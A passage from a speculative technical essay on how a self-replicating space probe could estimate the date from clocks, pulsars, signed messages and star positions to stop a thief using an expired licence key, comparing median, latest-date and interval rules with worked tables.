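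A probe could limit how fast its stored date advances, for example to at most two years for each year its clock counts. This would restore most of the lost protection. Lamport and Melliar-Smith require a small bound on each clock correction, and Ladd and Dansarie suggest rejecting Roughtime readings that fall too far from an earlier one, with a margin that widens as time passes.

A limit also slows legitimate corrections. The table shows how long a stored date stuck at 3020 would take to pass 3050, and how far a false future reading would push it ahead of the true date in ten years.

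| Fastest advance per year | Time to pass 3050 | Lead after ten years of a false future date |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | As far as the attacker likes |
| 10 years | 3 years | 90 years |
| 2 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 years | 27 years | 1 year |

With a limit of two years, a thief could use an expired key for 15 years if the verifier checked only the stored date. The verifier should therefore also check the current readings, and refuse a key if the stored date or any current reading is past the key's expiry date. It can then refuse the old key immediately based on the star readings, and the refusal becomes permanent once the stored date catches up. A false future reading stops copying while it lasts, and afterwards the probe loses at most the last ten years of a period.

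A genuine signed time message can move the stored date forward at once. Since a thief might have stolen the signing key, the verifier should require signatures from two separately kept keys before accepting any large jump.

### An expired key, step by step

Suppose the true year is 3250 and a thief holds the issuing key for 3000 to 3050, which expired 200 years ago. The target is a probe that lost power in 3020 and has just restarted. The thief is beaming an imitation of the Crab pulsar's signal at the probe and jamming all messages from the origin.

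| Source | Reading | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 3020 | It restarted from the last saved date |
| Pulsars | 3020, give or take 2 years | The Crab signal is false |
| Signed messages | 3020 or later | The last one arrived before the power failed |
| Stars | 3250, give or take 1 year | The thief has not touched the cameras |

The ratchet does not help here because the stored date is also 3020. If the probe had kept running until 3051, the key would already be useless. What happens next depends on the rule. The last two rows use Marzullo's method on all four sources and assume that one of them is wrong.

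| Rule | Accepted date | Forged licence | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of clock, pulsars and stars | 3020 | Accepted | Nothing |
| Latest date | 3250 | Refused | A false sky for every camera |
| All must agree | None | Refused | A false sky for every camera |
| Intervals, with the clock read as 3020 give or take 1 year | 3020 to 3021 | Accepted | Nothing |
| Intervals, with the clock read as "3020 or later" | 3020 to 3251 | Refused | A false sky for every camera |

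The median fails because two of its three sources give false dates. If the probe also estimated the date from its americium sample and the planets around its star, three of the five sources would be correct and the median would be 3250.

The interval method gives opposite answers depending on how the verifier interprets the restarted clock. If the verifier takes the clock's reading at face value, the clock is a second false source, which breaks the method's assumption that only one is wrong. If the verifier reads it as "3020 or later", the clock is correct but imprecise, and the pulsar is the only false source. The method then returns a range of 231 years, and the probe refuses the licence because most of those years lie outside the key's period.

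Under the median rule, the thief could use the key for 30 years, until the probe's clock reached 3050, and in that time the population could grow by a factor of 1.5. The thief would have to keep the link jammed for all 30 years, because one genuine message from the origin would raise the earliest possible date to about 3250.

Under the stricter rules, the thief must also falsify the star date. The thief could show every camera a false sky, break into the computer that processes the readings, or alter the reference date in the star catalogue after the verifier has checked its signature. A thief cannot do any of these by transmission alone, but might need only one after opening the probe. The americium sample is then the last obstacle, provided its detector has its own connection to the verifier.
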